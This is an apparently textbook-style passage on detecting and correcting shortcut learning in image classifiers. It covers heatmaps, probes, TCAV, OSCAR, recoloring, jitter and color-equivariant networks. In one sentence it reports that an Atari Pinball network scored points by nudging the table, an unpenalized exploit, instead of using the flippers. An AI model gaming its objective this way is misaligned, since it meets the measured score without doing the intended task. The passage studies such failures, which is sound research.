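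## Looking inside the model, and why heatmaps miss color

A behavioral test can only detect reliance on a cue the tester thought to change. With access to the model's internals, the tester can also calculate which parts of an image contributed to an answer, which sometimes exposes a cue nobody suspected. The usual way to display the result is an *attribution heatmap*, which marks each part of the image by how much it contributed.

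### How heatmaps work

The simplest heatmap shows a gradient. For each pixel, it shows how much a label's score would change if the pixel's value changed slightly. Training uses the same kind of calculation to correct the weights. SmoothGrad, a common refinement, averages the gradients over several noisy copies of the image.

*Class activation maps* (CAM) use the network's internal channels. Each channel has an activation map, a coarse grid with high values wherever the channel's preferred pattern appears in the image. If A_j(x) is the activation map of channel j for image x, and w_j^c is the channel's weight for label c, the heatmap is

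V_c(x) = Σ_j w_j^c A_j(x).

The original method takes the weights from the network's last layer. Grad-CAM, the best-known variant, calculates them from gradients. *VG-TIE* (2026), which applies Grad-CAM to medical records converted into images, describes each weight as the gradient of the label's score, averaged over the whole grid.

*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) divides the model's score f(x) among the input pixels. It works backward from the output, splitting each neuron's share among the neurons that feed into it according to their contributions. Each pixel p receives a relevance R_p, and Σ R_p = f(x).

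### The source tag on the horse photographs

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, applied LRP to two classifiers of everyday photographs, a deep neural network and a Fisher vector model. The Fisher vector model is an older design that classifies an image by statistics of its small patches. Both classifiers recognized horses very well on the test set of PASCAL VOC 2007, a public benchmark of 9,963 images.

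For some horse images, the neural network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector model's heatmap highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a tag naming the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse images had such a tag, and nobody had noticed that it was characteristic of that category.

The researchers then checked the heatmap by editing the images. Cutting out the tag considerably lowered the Fisher vector model's "horse" score but barely changed the neural network's. Adding a tag to a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector model's answer from "car" to "horse".

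Heatmaps can also show what a model ignores. For a network trained to play Atari Pinball, the maps highlighted high-scoring switches but never the flippers. The network was scoring by nudging the table, which the game did not penalize.

The researchers developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) to group similar heatmaps automatically, so that a person can look at a few examples from each group instead of inspecting thousands of maps by hand. The Fisher vector model's heatmaps for horse images fell into four groups: horses with riders, tags on upright images, tags on wide images, and hurdles or other riding equipment.

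SpRAy also found a shortcut in the neural network that the researchers had missed when they examined heatmaps for all 20 categories by hand. The network needed square inputs, so the researchers had padded the images at the borders. In airplane photographs, the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output. The heatmaps showed that the network relied on the border, but they could not show whether it used the border's blue color or its smoothness.

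### Why color and shape give the same map

The thousand digits have the same problem in a more serious form, because color and shape occupy exactly the same pixels. Suppose the digits are drawn in bright ink on black, and pixel p has a red value r_p and a green value g_p. A simple color rule and a simple shape rule could score an image for "zero" as follows:

color score = Σ_p (r_p − g_p)  and  shape score = Σ_p t_p (r_p + g_p).

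Here t_p is positive where zeros usually have ink and negative where ones do. The first rule ignores where the ink is, and the second ignores its color.

For rules this simple, a pixel's relevance is its value times its weight. For a red zero, that is r_p under the color rule and t_p r_p under the shape rule. Both are zero on the black background, and both highlight the ring of ink, apart from small variations in t_p. Separate maps for red and green would not help, because a red digit has no green values, so all the relevance falls on red under either rule.

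The plain gradient does distinguish the two rules. Under the color rule it is +1 in the red channel and −1 in the green channel at every pixel, including the background, while under the shape rule it is t_p in both. But the usual display merges the color channels into one brightness per pixel, which discards this difference. Gradients in deep networks are also much noisier than these.

CAM and Grad-CAM sum over channels, which discards the information about which feature a classifier uses. For example, if one channel responds to red and another to curved strokes, both are active along a red ring, so a classifier that uses only the first channel can have the same heatmap as one that uses only the second.

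*TextCAM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with computer-rendered scenes of red or blue cubes and balls. The researchers attached two linear classifiers to the same network, whose weights were held fixed. One classifier distinguished cubes from balls and the other red from blue. In an image of a blue cube, the two classifiers had nearly identical Grad-CAM maps, and the same was true in an image of a red ball. The paper shows only these two images, but the formula predicts the same result for any image in which both cues lie on one object.

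Heatmaps are therefore most useful for shortcuts that occupy their own region of the image, such as a source tag or the colored patch beside a skin lesion. Training methods that penalize unwanted heatmaps have the same limit. They can reduce a network's reliance on the patch, but not on the color of the lesion itself.

In a study published in *Communications Materials* on October 19, 2026, Redad Mehdi and colleagues at Case Western Reserve University compared two X-ray diffraction networks that relied on evidence in different places. According to Radar Digital's *AI uses noise to analyze X-rays accurately, study indicates*, both networks estimated the proportions of two crystal phases in a titanium alloy. One had first trained on ImageNet photographs, and the other had also trained on simulated diffraction patterns. The researchers then trained both on 250 experimental patterns.

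Both networks were accurate in ordinary tests. Attention maps and robustness tests showed that the first relied on background texture and pixel noise, while the second relied on Bragg reflections, which the crystal structure produces. Radar Digital gives no accuracy figures, so it is unclear how much the difference mattered under the altered conditions.

A highlighted background does not always indicate a shortcut. In *LiNiO2/NiO Phase Prediction Using Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), Grad-CAM maps for a few difficult diffraction patterns highlighted seemingly empty regions between the spots. These regions may contain legitimate evidence, because the absence of a spot can help rule out a crystal phase.

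### Finding a shortcut nobody suspects

The horse tag suggests that people can find a shortcut in heatmaps even when they don't suspect one. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this on models with known defects in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They used hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and planted one of three cues in the training images of a single class: a hospital's text tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background. They counted a model as defective if adding the cue to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class, and as normal if no cue moved more than 10%.

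Each heatmap was scored by how closely it resembled an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. A score of 1 means the maps are identical, 0.5 to 0.7 means moderate similarity, and anything above 0.75 means high similarity. When a defective model classified hand X-rays with the tag, four heatmap methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81, so someone who suspected the tag could see it in the maps.

But normal models often produced similar maps. Across the three datasets, their maps of tagged images scored between 0.41 and 0.81 against the same ideal. For plain gradients on the dog photographs, the normal model scored higher than the defective one, 0.76 to 0.71. A bright spot on a tag is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on the tag until someone removes it and checks whether the model's answer changes, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did.

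The researchers also compared the two kinds of model on images without the tag, since a user who doesn't know about the tag may have only those. They concluded that the heatmaps would not alert that user. Their numbers are less clear-cut, because three of the four methods gave similarities of only 0.32 to 0.42 between the models' maps. But the user would need a normal model to notice the difference, and a heatmap can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanation methods may detect unknown cues, and proposes a score for comparing methods of different types.

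Adebayo and colleagues also tested two other kinds of explanation. One lists the training images that most influenced an answer. The other, called TCAV, measures the effect of a user-chosen concept, such as stripes. The user supplies pictures with and without stripes, and TCAV finds the direction that separates them in the network's internal values. It then measures how often a small step in that direction raises the score for a given label. When the researchers tested for each cue, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but did not reliably detect the blur. It gave fewer false alarms than heatmaps.

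Finally, 200 people rated, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. About half of them had trained a machine-learning model. The table gives the median rating for the defective model.

| Explanation shown | Not told about possible cues | Told about possible cues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
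| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

The explanations made people more hesitant, but only those who had TCAV and knew what to look for rejected the model. Color was not among the planted cues. The blur is the closest comparison because, like color, it is a property of a region rather than a separate object. The methods had the most trouble detecting it.

### Comparing maps when people can't see the cue

Individual heatmaps are of little use when people can't see the cue. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) introduced OSCAR, which compares heatmaps statistically over a whole dataset. It uses three networks: the one under examination, a second trained for the same task on balanced data, and a third trained to predict the suspected attribute, such as a patient's sex.

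OSCAR divides every image into the same regions and ranks them by their average value in each network's heatmap. It then takes each region's median rank over all test images, which gives one ranking per network. Finally, it calculates a *partial correlation*, which measures how closely the examined network's ranking matches that of the attribute network, which predicts the attribute, after removing what the balanced network's ranking explains. A high value suggests the examined network uses the same regions as the attribute network.

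One experiment trained networks to recognize blond hair in photographs of faces from the CelebA dataset. In the 10,000 training images, nearly all the blond people were women and nearly all the others were men, with only 25 exceptions of each kind. The partial correlation with the gender network was 0.96 for a ResNet-50 and 0.85 for an InceptionV3 network. As the researchers added exceptions, the correlation fell and eventually became negative, and the regions that contributed most shifted from the lower face to the hair. On chest X-rays, where sex predicted fluid around the lungs, the correlation fell toward zero and the contributions spread over much of the image.

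To check whether the regions mattered, the researchers changed how strongly each one counted in the network's final stage, without changing the trained weights. On the faces, the ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy rose from 20.8% to 74.8%. Randomly displaced versions of the same adjustment averaged 21.1%, so the location mattered. InceptionV3 rose from 17.2% to 38.0%, but the random versions also reached 27.1%. On the chest X-rays, one network improved by about 4 points and the other became slightly worse, so the adjustment helped little when the cue was spread out.

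Like G-AUDIT, OSCAR can find an invisible cue only if someone has labeled the suspected attribute. It also needs images that line up, and it still compares only locations. For the colored digits, the color network and the balanced network would both rank the inked regions highest. Subtracting the balanced ranking would remove most of the agreement meant to reveal the shortcut.

### Color in the representation and color in the decision

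A more direct way to look for color is a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained to predict ink color from the network's internal values. Hermann and Lampinen's decoding procedure was such a probe. It recovered color perfectly even from untrained networks, so a successful color probe is very weak evidence that a trained network uses color.

Achara and colleagues found the same for gender and sex. A probe predicted gender from the biased ResNet-50 blond-hair classifier with an AUC of 0.982, and from the balanced version with 0.972, although the balanced network had much better worst-group accuracy. On chest X-rays, a probe predicted sex with an AUC of 0.924 from the biased ResNet-50 and 0.909 from the balanced one. The difference was larger for InceptionV3, at 0.877 and 0.758, but the balanced network still contained a good deal of information about sex.

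To see why in the digit example, suppose a network reduces each image to two numbers, c and s. The first, c, is +1 for red ink and −1 for green. The second, s, is +1 for a shape that looks like a zero and −1 for one that looks like a one. The shape-only rule gives "zero" a score of 2.20s, and the best combined rule gives it 2.94c + 2.20s. The weights 2.94 and 2.20 are the natural logarithms of the odds, 19 and 9. Each rule predicts "zero" when its score is positive.

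| Test on matched digits | Shape-only rule | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a color probe | 100% | 100% |
| Answers changed by setting c to zero | 0% | 14% |
| Answers changed by reversing c | 0% | 100% |

The probe gives the same result for both rules because its result depends only on the two numbers, not on the weights the decision gives them. Changing c tests those weights. Setting c to zero is the internal version of the grayscale test, and it misses most of the combined rule's reliance on color for the same reason as that test does. Reversing c while keeping s fixed is the internal version of recoloring the digit, and it reveals all of that reliance.

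Real networks rarely store color in a single number, so the tester first has to find the directions in the internal values that encode it. The tester can get a good estimate by running the same digits in both inks and averaging the differences in those values, since the shape is the same in each pair. A probe trained on the original thousand digits is less reliable because shape also predicts color in those digits, so the probe may partly learn shape. The tester should also make equally large changes in random directions and check that the shape is still readable afterward.

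TCAV comes closer than a probe to measuring whether a classifier uses a concept, because it tests whether moving the activations slightly toward that concept raises the label's score. But it counts only how often the score rises, so a tiny effect of color on every image would give the same result as a decisive one.

A classifier may still rely on a cue even if removing the direction for that cue has no effect. Achara and colleagues removed the direction for gender or sex from their biased classifiers and saw no change in performance, even though the low worst-group accuracy indicates that the classifiers used related information. That information may also have been present in other directions.

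### A color removal in practice

Zhao and colleagues combined several of these ideas in TextCAM, a method that adds words to a heatmap. For each channel, TextCAM finds the training images with the strongest and weakest responses and uses CLIP to identify what distinguishes them. It combines the results using the heatmap's channel weights, then selects the words that fit best. The method was tested on the two classifiers with nearly identical heatmaps, using 100 images for each and a list of six words. It chose the correct shape word for one classifier and the correct color word for the other on every image.

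Color and shape varied independently in those scenes. If most balls in a dataset are red, the images that most strongly activate a ball-detecting channel will also be mostly red, so the method may label the channel "red".

In a further experiment, the researchers trained a linear classifier on the 2,048 channels of a frozen ResNet-50 to tell cubes, balls and cylinders apart. In the training images, 90% of the cubes were blue, 90% of the balls red and 90% of the cylinders yellow. They then trained a linear color probe on the same channels and picked the 64 channels with the largest weights for each color, which gave 175 distinct channels. At test time they set these channels to zero without retraining anything.

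| Images (300 in each set) | Color matches shape | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation set | 90% | 87.67% | 95.33% |
| Balanced test set | 33% | 75.67% | 84.33% |

The rise in accuracy from 87.67% to 95.33% was therefore measured on a matched set, which has the same color bias as the training data. Accuracy rose by a similar amount on the balanced set, which is the relevant one. The Grad-CAM maps changed little, as expected if they show only where the object is.

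Zhao and colleagues conclude that the removal reduced reliance on the shortcut, but results on the two sets give little support for this. Accuracy was 12 points higher on the biased set than on the other set before the removal and 11 points higher after it. If accuracy on each type of image, aligned or conflict, is the same in both sets, the removal raised it from about 90% to 97% on aligned images and from about 69% to 78% on conflict images. The gap between the two types shrank only from 21 to 19 points, a change well within sampling error for sets of 300.

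The classifier therefore got better at recognizing shapes in general, but it seems to have benefited from a matching color almost as much as before. One possible reason is that the 175 channels were adding noise to the decision. The researchers also report that TextCAM's descriptions shifted from color words to shape words, but removing the most color-related channels would tend to cause that shift whether or not the classifier had relied on them.

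Setting 175 randomly chosen channels to zero would show how much of the improvement was specific to color. The researchers could test the reliance on color directly by rendering each object in all three colors, swapping only the color-related part of the internal values between the versions, and counting how often the predicted shape changes, before and after the removal.

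## Correcting the data: balancing, recoloring and augmentation

When color predicts the label better than shape does, even an ideal learner will rely on color, so the most direct remedy is to change the training images until color no longer predicts the label. Developers can add images, edit existing ones, or distort them during training. These methods differ in how much they reduce the agreement between color and label and in how much useful information they destroy.

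A successful correction lowers accuracy on matched data, from 95% to 90% on the digits, so a developer should not judge it by a matched test set.

### Collecting conflict examples

The digit dataset has 950 aligned examples and 50 conflict examples. Adding 900 conflict examples (450 green 0s and 450 red 1s) would lower the agreement between color and label to 50%, so color would carry no information about the label. Adding only 56 would lower agreement to just below 90%, and the most accurate rule would then follow shape. A real network might still follow color at that point because color is easier to extract, so 56 is a minimum.

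New images from a new source should include aligned examples as well as conflict examples. If all 900 were conflict examples from another school, on visibly different paper, a network could link color to the labels one way on the old paper and the opposite way on the new. It would then label 1,850 of the 1,900 images correctly without using shape. Adding aligned examples from the new school would make that rule fail on the new paper.

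Collecting new examples is slow, but it is the best choice when nobody can edit the cue convincingly or when the missing combination itself matters, such as a malignant skin lesion beside a colored patch. Giving extra weight to the 50 conflict examples already in the dataset takes less work but adds no new handwriting samples.

### Recoloring and hue jitter

A program can recolor a digit image without changing its shape by swapping the red and green channels. If color agrees with the label in 95% of the images, assigning colors at random to a share q of them reduces agreement to 0.95 − 0.45q. Recoloring a ninth of the images this way reduces it to 90%, and recoloring all of them reduces it to 50%. If the program picks a new random color each time an image is used in training, the network trains on every digit in both colors.

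Photographs are harder to recolor because the program has to separate the object from its background and may leave traces at the edges. If it edits only aligned examples, the classifier can use those traces to identify the images with reversed colors. Every image should therefore go through the same editing step, even if it keeps its color. Random recoloring is the best choice when the cue is known and the edit is clean.

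*Color jitter* shifts the hue, saturation or brightness of a whole image by a random amount each time the network trains on it. Jitter is the easiest remedy to apply to photographs because nobody has to locate the object, but a narrow range of shifts may have no effect. Red and green lie 120 degrees apart on the color wheel. If hues shift by up to 60 degrees either way, the two ranges only just meet, so the original ink can still be identified from the shifted hue and agreement stays at 95%. With shifts of up to 90 degrees, a third of the digits take on a hue that either ink could have produced, and agreement falls to 80%. Shifts over the whole wheel lower it to 50%.

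Lengyel, Strafforello and colleagues (2023), in *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, measured the benefit of jitter by rotating the hues of test images through the full circle and averaging the accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, jitter raised this average from 47.0% to 69.1% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 2 percentage points. AugMix, a general-purpose method that blends several distorted copies of an image, reached 72.6% on unaltered images but 51.4% under hue shifts.

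Jitter in one color property may not protect against changes in another. In *A Hypertoroidal Covering for Perfect Color Equivariance*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) darkened the test images of six datasets. Networks trained with jitter made fewer errors than networks trained without it on five of the datasets, but on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, their error rate rose from 36.8% to 63.6%.

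### Grayscale and stain color

Converting every image to grayscale, both in training and in use, is reasonable when color carries no legitimate information. This removes hue, but the cue can remain as a difference in brightness. On the digits, agreement would stay at 95%, because the usual formula turns the two inks into different grays.

An experiment by Lengyel and colleagues probably shows that grayscale conversion can leave traces of hue. They gave each of ten digit classes its own hue, then varied how widely hues scattered within each class. A network given grayscale versions of the images scored 89.9% when class fixed the hue exactly and 79.9% when hue was nearly random. If the conversion had removed all trace of hue, the two sets would have looked the same.

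Grayscale and wide hue jitter are poor choices for stained tissue because they disturb the contrasts that pathologists use. *Stain normalization* moves each slide's colors toward those of a reference slide, while *stain augmentation* randomly varies the overall tint during training. Normalization lowers the agreement between color and label only as far as it removes the differences between laboratories, and Howard and colleagues' networks could still identify the hospital afterward. Augmentation makes tint an unreliable cue without matching every slide to a reference, so it is probably safer when slides will come from new laboratories. Neither method removes other differences between hospitals, such as the sharpness of their scanners.

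### Stylized and edge-based training

Stylized training repaints each photograph in the colors and brushwork of a randomly chosen painting. Texture and color then barely predict the class, while outlines mostly survive. A network trained only on stylized images is much less accurate on ordinary photographs. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) reports that a ResNet-50 trained this way scored 60.1% on ordinary ImageNet photographs, compared with 76.1% after standard training.

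The event-camera method of Kihara and colleagues, which favors edges because brightness changes mainly there, reduces accuracy less. Their network scored 69.7% on ordinary ImageNet photographs, about 4 points below the standard network. In grayscale, its accuracy fell by 5.1 points, less than half the standard network's drop. A version trained only on the event model's outputs scored 53.5% on ordinary photographs.

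Another option is to train partly on shape-only images. In *Perceptual Inductive Bias Is What You Need Before Contrastive Learning*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) taught self-supervised networks to match photographs with groups of similar silhouettes. After 100 passes through a 100-category subset of ImageNet, these networks reached 70.2% accuracy, compared with 61.7% for MoCo v2, a common method that doesn't use silhouettes. After 400 passes, they reached only 71.8%, compared with 77.0% for MoCo v2. The best result, 78.0%, came from using silhouettes as a warm-up for 100 passes and then training without them for 300. The experiment did not test whether this warm-up protects a network from a shortcut in the later data.

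### How much agreement is too much?

Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, varied cue-label agreement in steps and measured its effect on conflict examples. They blended an artificial texture into CIFAR-10 photographs at 35% strength. With probability p the texture was the one assigned to the photograph's own category, and otherwise it belonged to another category, so p is the agreement and 10% is chance. For K equally common labels, such a cue carries

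I = log₂ K + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p) / (K − 1))

bits of information about the label. With two labels and p = 0.95, this gives the 0.71 bits found earlier for ink color.

In the first experiment, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the outputs of each of seven fixed feature extractors, which ranged from raw pixels to large pretrained networks. The table gives averages over all seven.

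| Agreement in training | Information in texture | Accuracy, matched | Accuracy, conflict | Conflict answers matching texture | Accuracy, texture removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 0 bits | 57.9% | 56.9% | 4.9% | 65.9% |
| 25% | 0.13 | 72.0% | 55.2% | 9.9% | 66.1% |
| 50% | 0.74 | 84.0% | 50.8% | 18.3% | 65.7% |
| 75% | 1.72 | 91.3% | 44.9% | 29.3% | 62.7% |
| 100% | 3.32 | 100.0% | 11.4% | 85.5% | 35.6% |
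| 100%, images degraded | 3.32 | 83.6% | 5.6% | 77.3% | 12.9% |

Almost three quarters of the drop in accuracy on conflict examples occurs between 75% and 100% agreement, as the share of training images whose texture contradicts their label falls from a quarter to zero. The experiment has no step in between, so it doesn't show what happens at the 95% agreement used for the digits. Accuracy in the texture-removed column barely changes up to 75%, although conflict accuracy has already fallen by 12 points, so a suppression test alone would have missed this early drop.

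Degrading the images did not help, because the texture still predicted the label perfectly. With features from a Vision Transformer, classifiers trained at 50% agreement between texture and label scored 72.5% on conflict examples, while those trained on degraded images with perfect agreement scored 3.7%. Both scored about 89% on matched images. Blurring images or adding noise therefore does not replace the need to break the link between cue and label.

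The pattern held at every texture strength the researchers tried. At 15% strength, conflict accuracy fell from 70.4% at chance agreement to 28.2% at perfect agreement. At 50% strength, it fell from 52.0% to 7.8%. On ten classes of textured handwritten digits, it fell from 58.9% to 0.5%.

#### When the shortcut returns in fine-tuning

The researchers also trained a small convolutional network and a ResNet-18 end to end, so that the features could adapt to the texture. These networks scored 30.5% on conflict examples when texture agreed with the label at chance level, but only 8.8% at 75% agreement. Part of that drop is statistically justified, because the networks could recognize only about a third of the objects without help from texture. A texture that was right 75% of the time was therefore the better cue for them. How low agreement has to be depends on how well the network can use the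 intended cue.

The researchers then *fine-tuned* these networks, meaning they continued training them on new data, here images rich in the texture shortcut. After one pass through these images, the accuracy of the networks trained at chance agreement fell from 30.5% to 4.7% on conflict examples, and 82.7% of their answers on those examples matched the texture. After 48 passes, all of their answers on those examples matched the texture.

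The loss was slower on handwritten digits. A small convolutional network that had started at 25% agreement still scored 63.3% on conflict examples after one pass of shortcut-rich fine-tuning, and a small attention-based network scored 95.4%. The digits were easier to recognize and the dataset was probably much smaller, so one pass changed the network less. Training on balanced data first can delay a shortcut, but color reliance is likely to return if a developer then fine-tunes the network on the original thousand digits, so the fine-tuning data need correcting as much as the initial training data.

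### Removing one cue can promote another

Removing color does little if another easy cue still predicts the label. Park and colleagues drew their textures in gray on four classes of digits, and the pattern alone was enough to lower conflict accuracy from 81.4% when texture and label agreed at chance to 2.6% when they agreed perfectly. With random colors, conflict accuracy fell from 82.6% to 4.6%.

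Li and colleagues built a dataset called UrbanCars to study two shortcuts at once. Each image shows a car in the center, an object to its right and a background, pasted together from other photographs. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, the background (such as an alley or a forest road) matches the car type 95% of the time, and so does the object (such as a fireplug or a cow), independently of the background. Both cues therefore match the car type in 90.25% of training images, only the background matches in 4.75%, only the object matches in another 4.75%, and neither matches in 0.25%.

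The table shows accuracy weighted by these frequencies, then how many points lower it is when one or both cues conflict with the car.

| Training method | Weighted accuracy | Drop, background conflicts | Drop, object conflicts | Drop, both conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| CutMix (pastes in pieces of other images) | 96.6% | 45.0 | 4.8 | 86.5 |
| CF+F (edits the cues) | 96.8% | 16.0 | −0.4 | 19.4 |
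| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

Reducing a classifier's reliance on one cue can increase its reliance on another. CutMix reduced the accuracy drop from conflicting objects but tripled the drop from conflicting backgrounds. When four methods that adjust training using recorded cue values received only the background labels, the drop from conflicting objects grew from 11.3 points to between 13.6 and 36.4.

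Their own method, Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate final layer for each type of augmentation. Another classifier estimates which kind of change a test image has undergone and weights the layers accordingly. The method did well on both shortcuts, but someone has to know the shortcuts and supply an augmentation for each.

The researchers' evidence from ImageNet is weaker. Many training photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, and adding a similar watermark to all test images lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. The watermark also raised accuracy on cartons by 30 points for a standard classifier and by 36 for one trained with texture augmentation. The researchers count the larger gain as greater reliance on the watermark, but ImageNet has only 50 test images of cartons, so the six-point difference amounts to three images.

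#### Why correcting color can make another group worse

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) explains the effect with a linear model that adds the log-odds of independent cues, as we did for color and shape in the digit example. Suppose pen-stroke thickness also matches the label in 95% of the thousand digits, independently of color. Color and thickness then each give odds of 19 to 1, and shape gives 9 to 1. The table shows the accuracy of the best combined rule before and after random recoloring.

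| Digits | Before recoloring | After recoloring |
|---|---|---|
| Color and thickness both right | 100% | 100% |
| Color wrong, thickness right | 90% | 100% |
| Color right, thickness wrong | 90% | 0% |
| Both wrong | 0% | 0% |

Before the correction, when color is right and thickness is wrong, the two cancel and shape determines the prediction. Recoloring removes the support from color, so thickness outweighs shape by 19 to 9, even though the rule gives thickness the same weight as before. In real networks, gradient starvation may make this worse, because a network that can no longer use color is more likely to learn the next easy cue.

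In this model, Alavi proves that correcting more cues can harm individual groups but never lowers worst-group accuracy. The label-based results on UrbanCars fit this. Correcting for the background alone hurt images with a conflicting object, but it reduced the drop where both cues conflicted from 68.5 points to between 25.2 and 58.9. The theorem also shows that a developer can leave some shortcuts in place if the intended cue outweighs the sum of those that remain. For the digits, the developer has to correct both color and thickness. If thickness matched the label only 80% of the time (odds of 4 to 1), it could not outweigh shape, and correcting color would be enough.

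Automatic editing is also risky because an image generator told to recolor a digit may deform it. With thickness at 80%, the model tolerates such label-destroying edits in up to 12.5% of the training images, a limit that would rise to 50% if thickness were also corrected.

Alavi's procedure, PEEL, tests candidate edits on the current model and keeps those that change its scores most. A person checks a sample, and the model is then retrained on edited images. On Waterbirds and UrbanCars, a version that proposes edits based on the model's mistakes beat methods that use group labels, provided it could choose from the exact editing operations for those benchmarks. With automatically generated edits, this version beat standard training on five of six benchmarks but did worse than with exact edits.

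These successes involve shortcuts that someone deliberately added to the data. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that a test for known shortcuts can't show that a corrected model uses meaningful features. *MiMu* (2025), which proposes a method for reducing several shortcuts in transformers, describes the effects of interactions between shortcuts as unknown. After correcting the data for color, a developer should therefore repeat the dataset audit and the group tests for the other cues.

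### When the task needs color

Color is partly legitimate evidence in skin-lesion diagnosis. Lucieri, Schmeisser and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Shape-Bias of Deep Learning for Dermoscopic Skin Lesion Classification*, measured its value in two collections of magnified skin photographs, one from the ISIC archive and a smaller one. They used each collection for two tasks, choosing among several diagnoses and the simpler one of separating melanoma from ordinary moles. They scrambled the positions of all pixels to isolate color, and turned the photographs into sketches to remove it. They then trained a separate ResNet-50 on each version.

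Color was the most informative single property, ahead of texture and shape. But removing color reduced performance less than expected from this ranking, possibly because shape and texture together form features that neither provides alone. Networks trained on ordinary photographs also did poorly on the altered ones, so they had learned to rely on combinations of properties.

The researchers then tried an augmentation meant to encourage classifiers to use shape. Fourier analysis divides an image into wave patterns. The positions of the waves mainly encode edges, while their strengths encode more of the color. The augmentation combines the positions from one image with the strengths from another and keeps the first image's label. Accuracy fell from 85.9% to 82.8% on the ISIC task with eight diagnoses, and from 69.1% to 66.1% and 82.0% to 80.4% on the two tasks from the smaller collection. It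 hardly changed on the ISIC melanoma task, where the reverse augmentation, which keeps the label of the image that supplies the strengths, raised accuracy from 88.5% to 89.2%.

These results are a reason not to suppress color by default, but they don't show that all of its value is diagnostic. The test images came from the same collections as the training images, and the ISIC archive contains colored patches and traces of different cameras. Scrambling the pixels preserves the colors of both patches and lesions. A developer would have to remove the patches and camera traces, or test on images from other clinics, to find out how much of color's value is diagnostic.

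#### Sharing shape detectors across colors

An ordinary convolutional filter that detects a curved red stroke may miss the same stroke in green, so a network trained on 475 red zeros and 25 green ones learns much less about the green ones. Lengyel and colleagues address this with *color-equivariant* layers, which apply each filter in several hues. With three hues, they rotate the filter around the color wheel in steps of 120 degrees, each of which turns red into green, green into blue and blue into red. The layer stores the responses for each hue in a separate slot, so when a red zero becomes green, the same responses appear in a different slot.

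A layer Φ is equivariant if Φ(Tx) = T′Φ(x), where T changes the hue of the input x and T′ moves the responses between slots. It is invariant if Φ(Tx) = Φ(x), meaning that changing the hue does not change the output. Taking the maximum over the slots makes an equivariant network invariant to these hue rotations.

Color equivariance helps most when color matters but some colors are rare. In one experiment, networks had to name both a digit and its color after training on 1,514 images, in which some of the 30 combinations were far more common than others. On a balanced test set, the equivariant network reached 91.4% accuracy and an ordinary one 71.6%. The invariant versions stayed below 30% because they could not distinguish the colors.

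Jitter improved robustness on photographs more than equivariance did. The table shows results for Flowers-102, a set of flower photographs in which color helps identify the species.

| Network | Original images | Average over hue shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 66.8% | 13.4% |
| Standard, with jitter | 68.8% | 68.4% |
| Equivariant | 68.2% | 33.3% |
| Equivariant, with jitter | 74.2% | 73.9% |

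The equivariant network without jitter did well only near the three hue rotations built into it. Combining equivariance with jitter worked best on this dataset, though on several others jitter alone did about as well. With three hues and filters three pixels wide, an equivariant layer needs about four times as many multiplications and a third more parameters. The researchers made their networks narrower to compensate, and on ImageNet a fully equivariant network scored 66.9%, against 69.7% for a standard one. Using equivariant layers only in the first half of the network raised accuracy to 70.0%.

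Equivariance does not by itself remove a color shortcut. Color still matches the label in 95% of the thousand digits, and the slots still reveal the ink, so the last layer can label by color. Equivariance helps a network recognize green zeros as zeros, but the network won't learn to use that ability unless doing so reduces its error on the training data. For the digits, random recoloring works better. Equivariance suits tasks like flower identification, where color is useful evidence but the training set doesn't cover every color well.

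Later work extends the idea to other color properties. *Learning Color Equivariant Representations* (2024) reports that hue-equivariant networks kept their accuracy on digits in shifted hues and needed less training data than conventional networks. Saturation and brightness are harder because, unlike hue, they have a minimum and a maximum, so a shift can push values past a limit and lose information. Yang and colleagues solve this by mapping the range onto a circle, where a value rises to the maximum and then comes back down.

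They tested the result on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from five hospitals. A standard ResNet-50 had an error rate of 28.9%. Equivariance to hue hardly changed this (27.5%), while equivariance to saturation reduced it to 12.1%. Saturation was also unevenly distributed across the dataset, which suggests that stain augmentation for such slides should vary saturation as well as hue. Equivariance to all three properties gave an error rate of 20.0%, worse than saturation alone, perhaps because the researchers kept the number of parameters fixed, so each added property left fewer filters. The comparison did not include a standard network trained with stain augmentation, which might have closed much of the gap, as jitter did on the flowers.

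## Correcting the training: reweighting, robust objectives and retraining the last layer

A developer who can't collect new images or edit the existing ones can still change how the network learns from them. Some methods for doing this require a color label on every image, others require only a record of where each image came from, and a few require nothing beyond the ordinary labels.

### Group labels for every image

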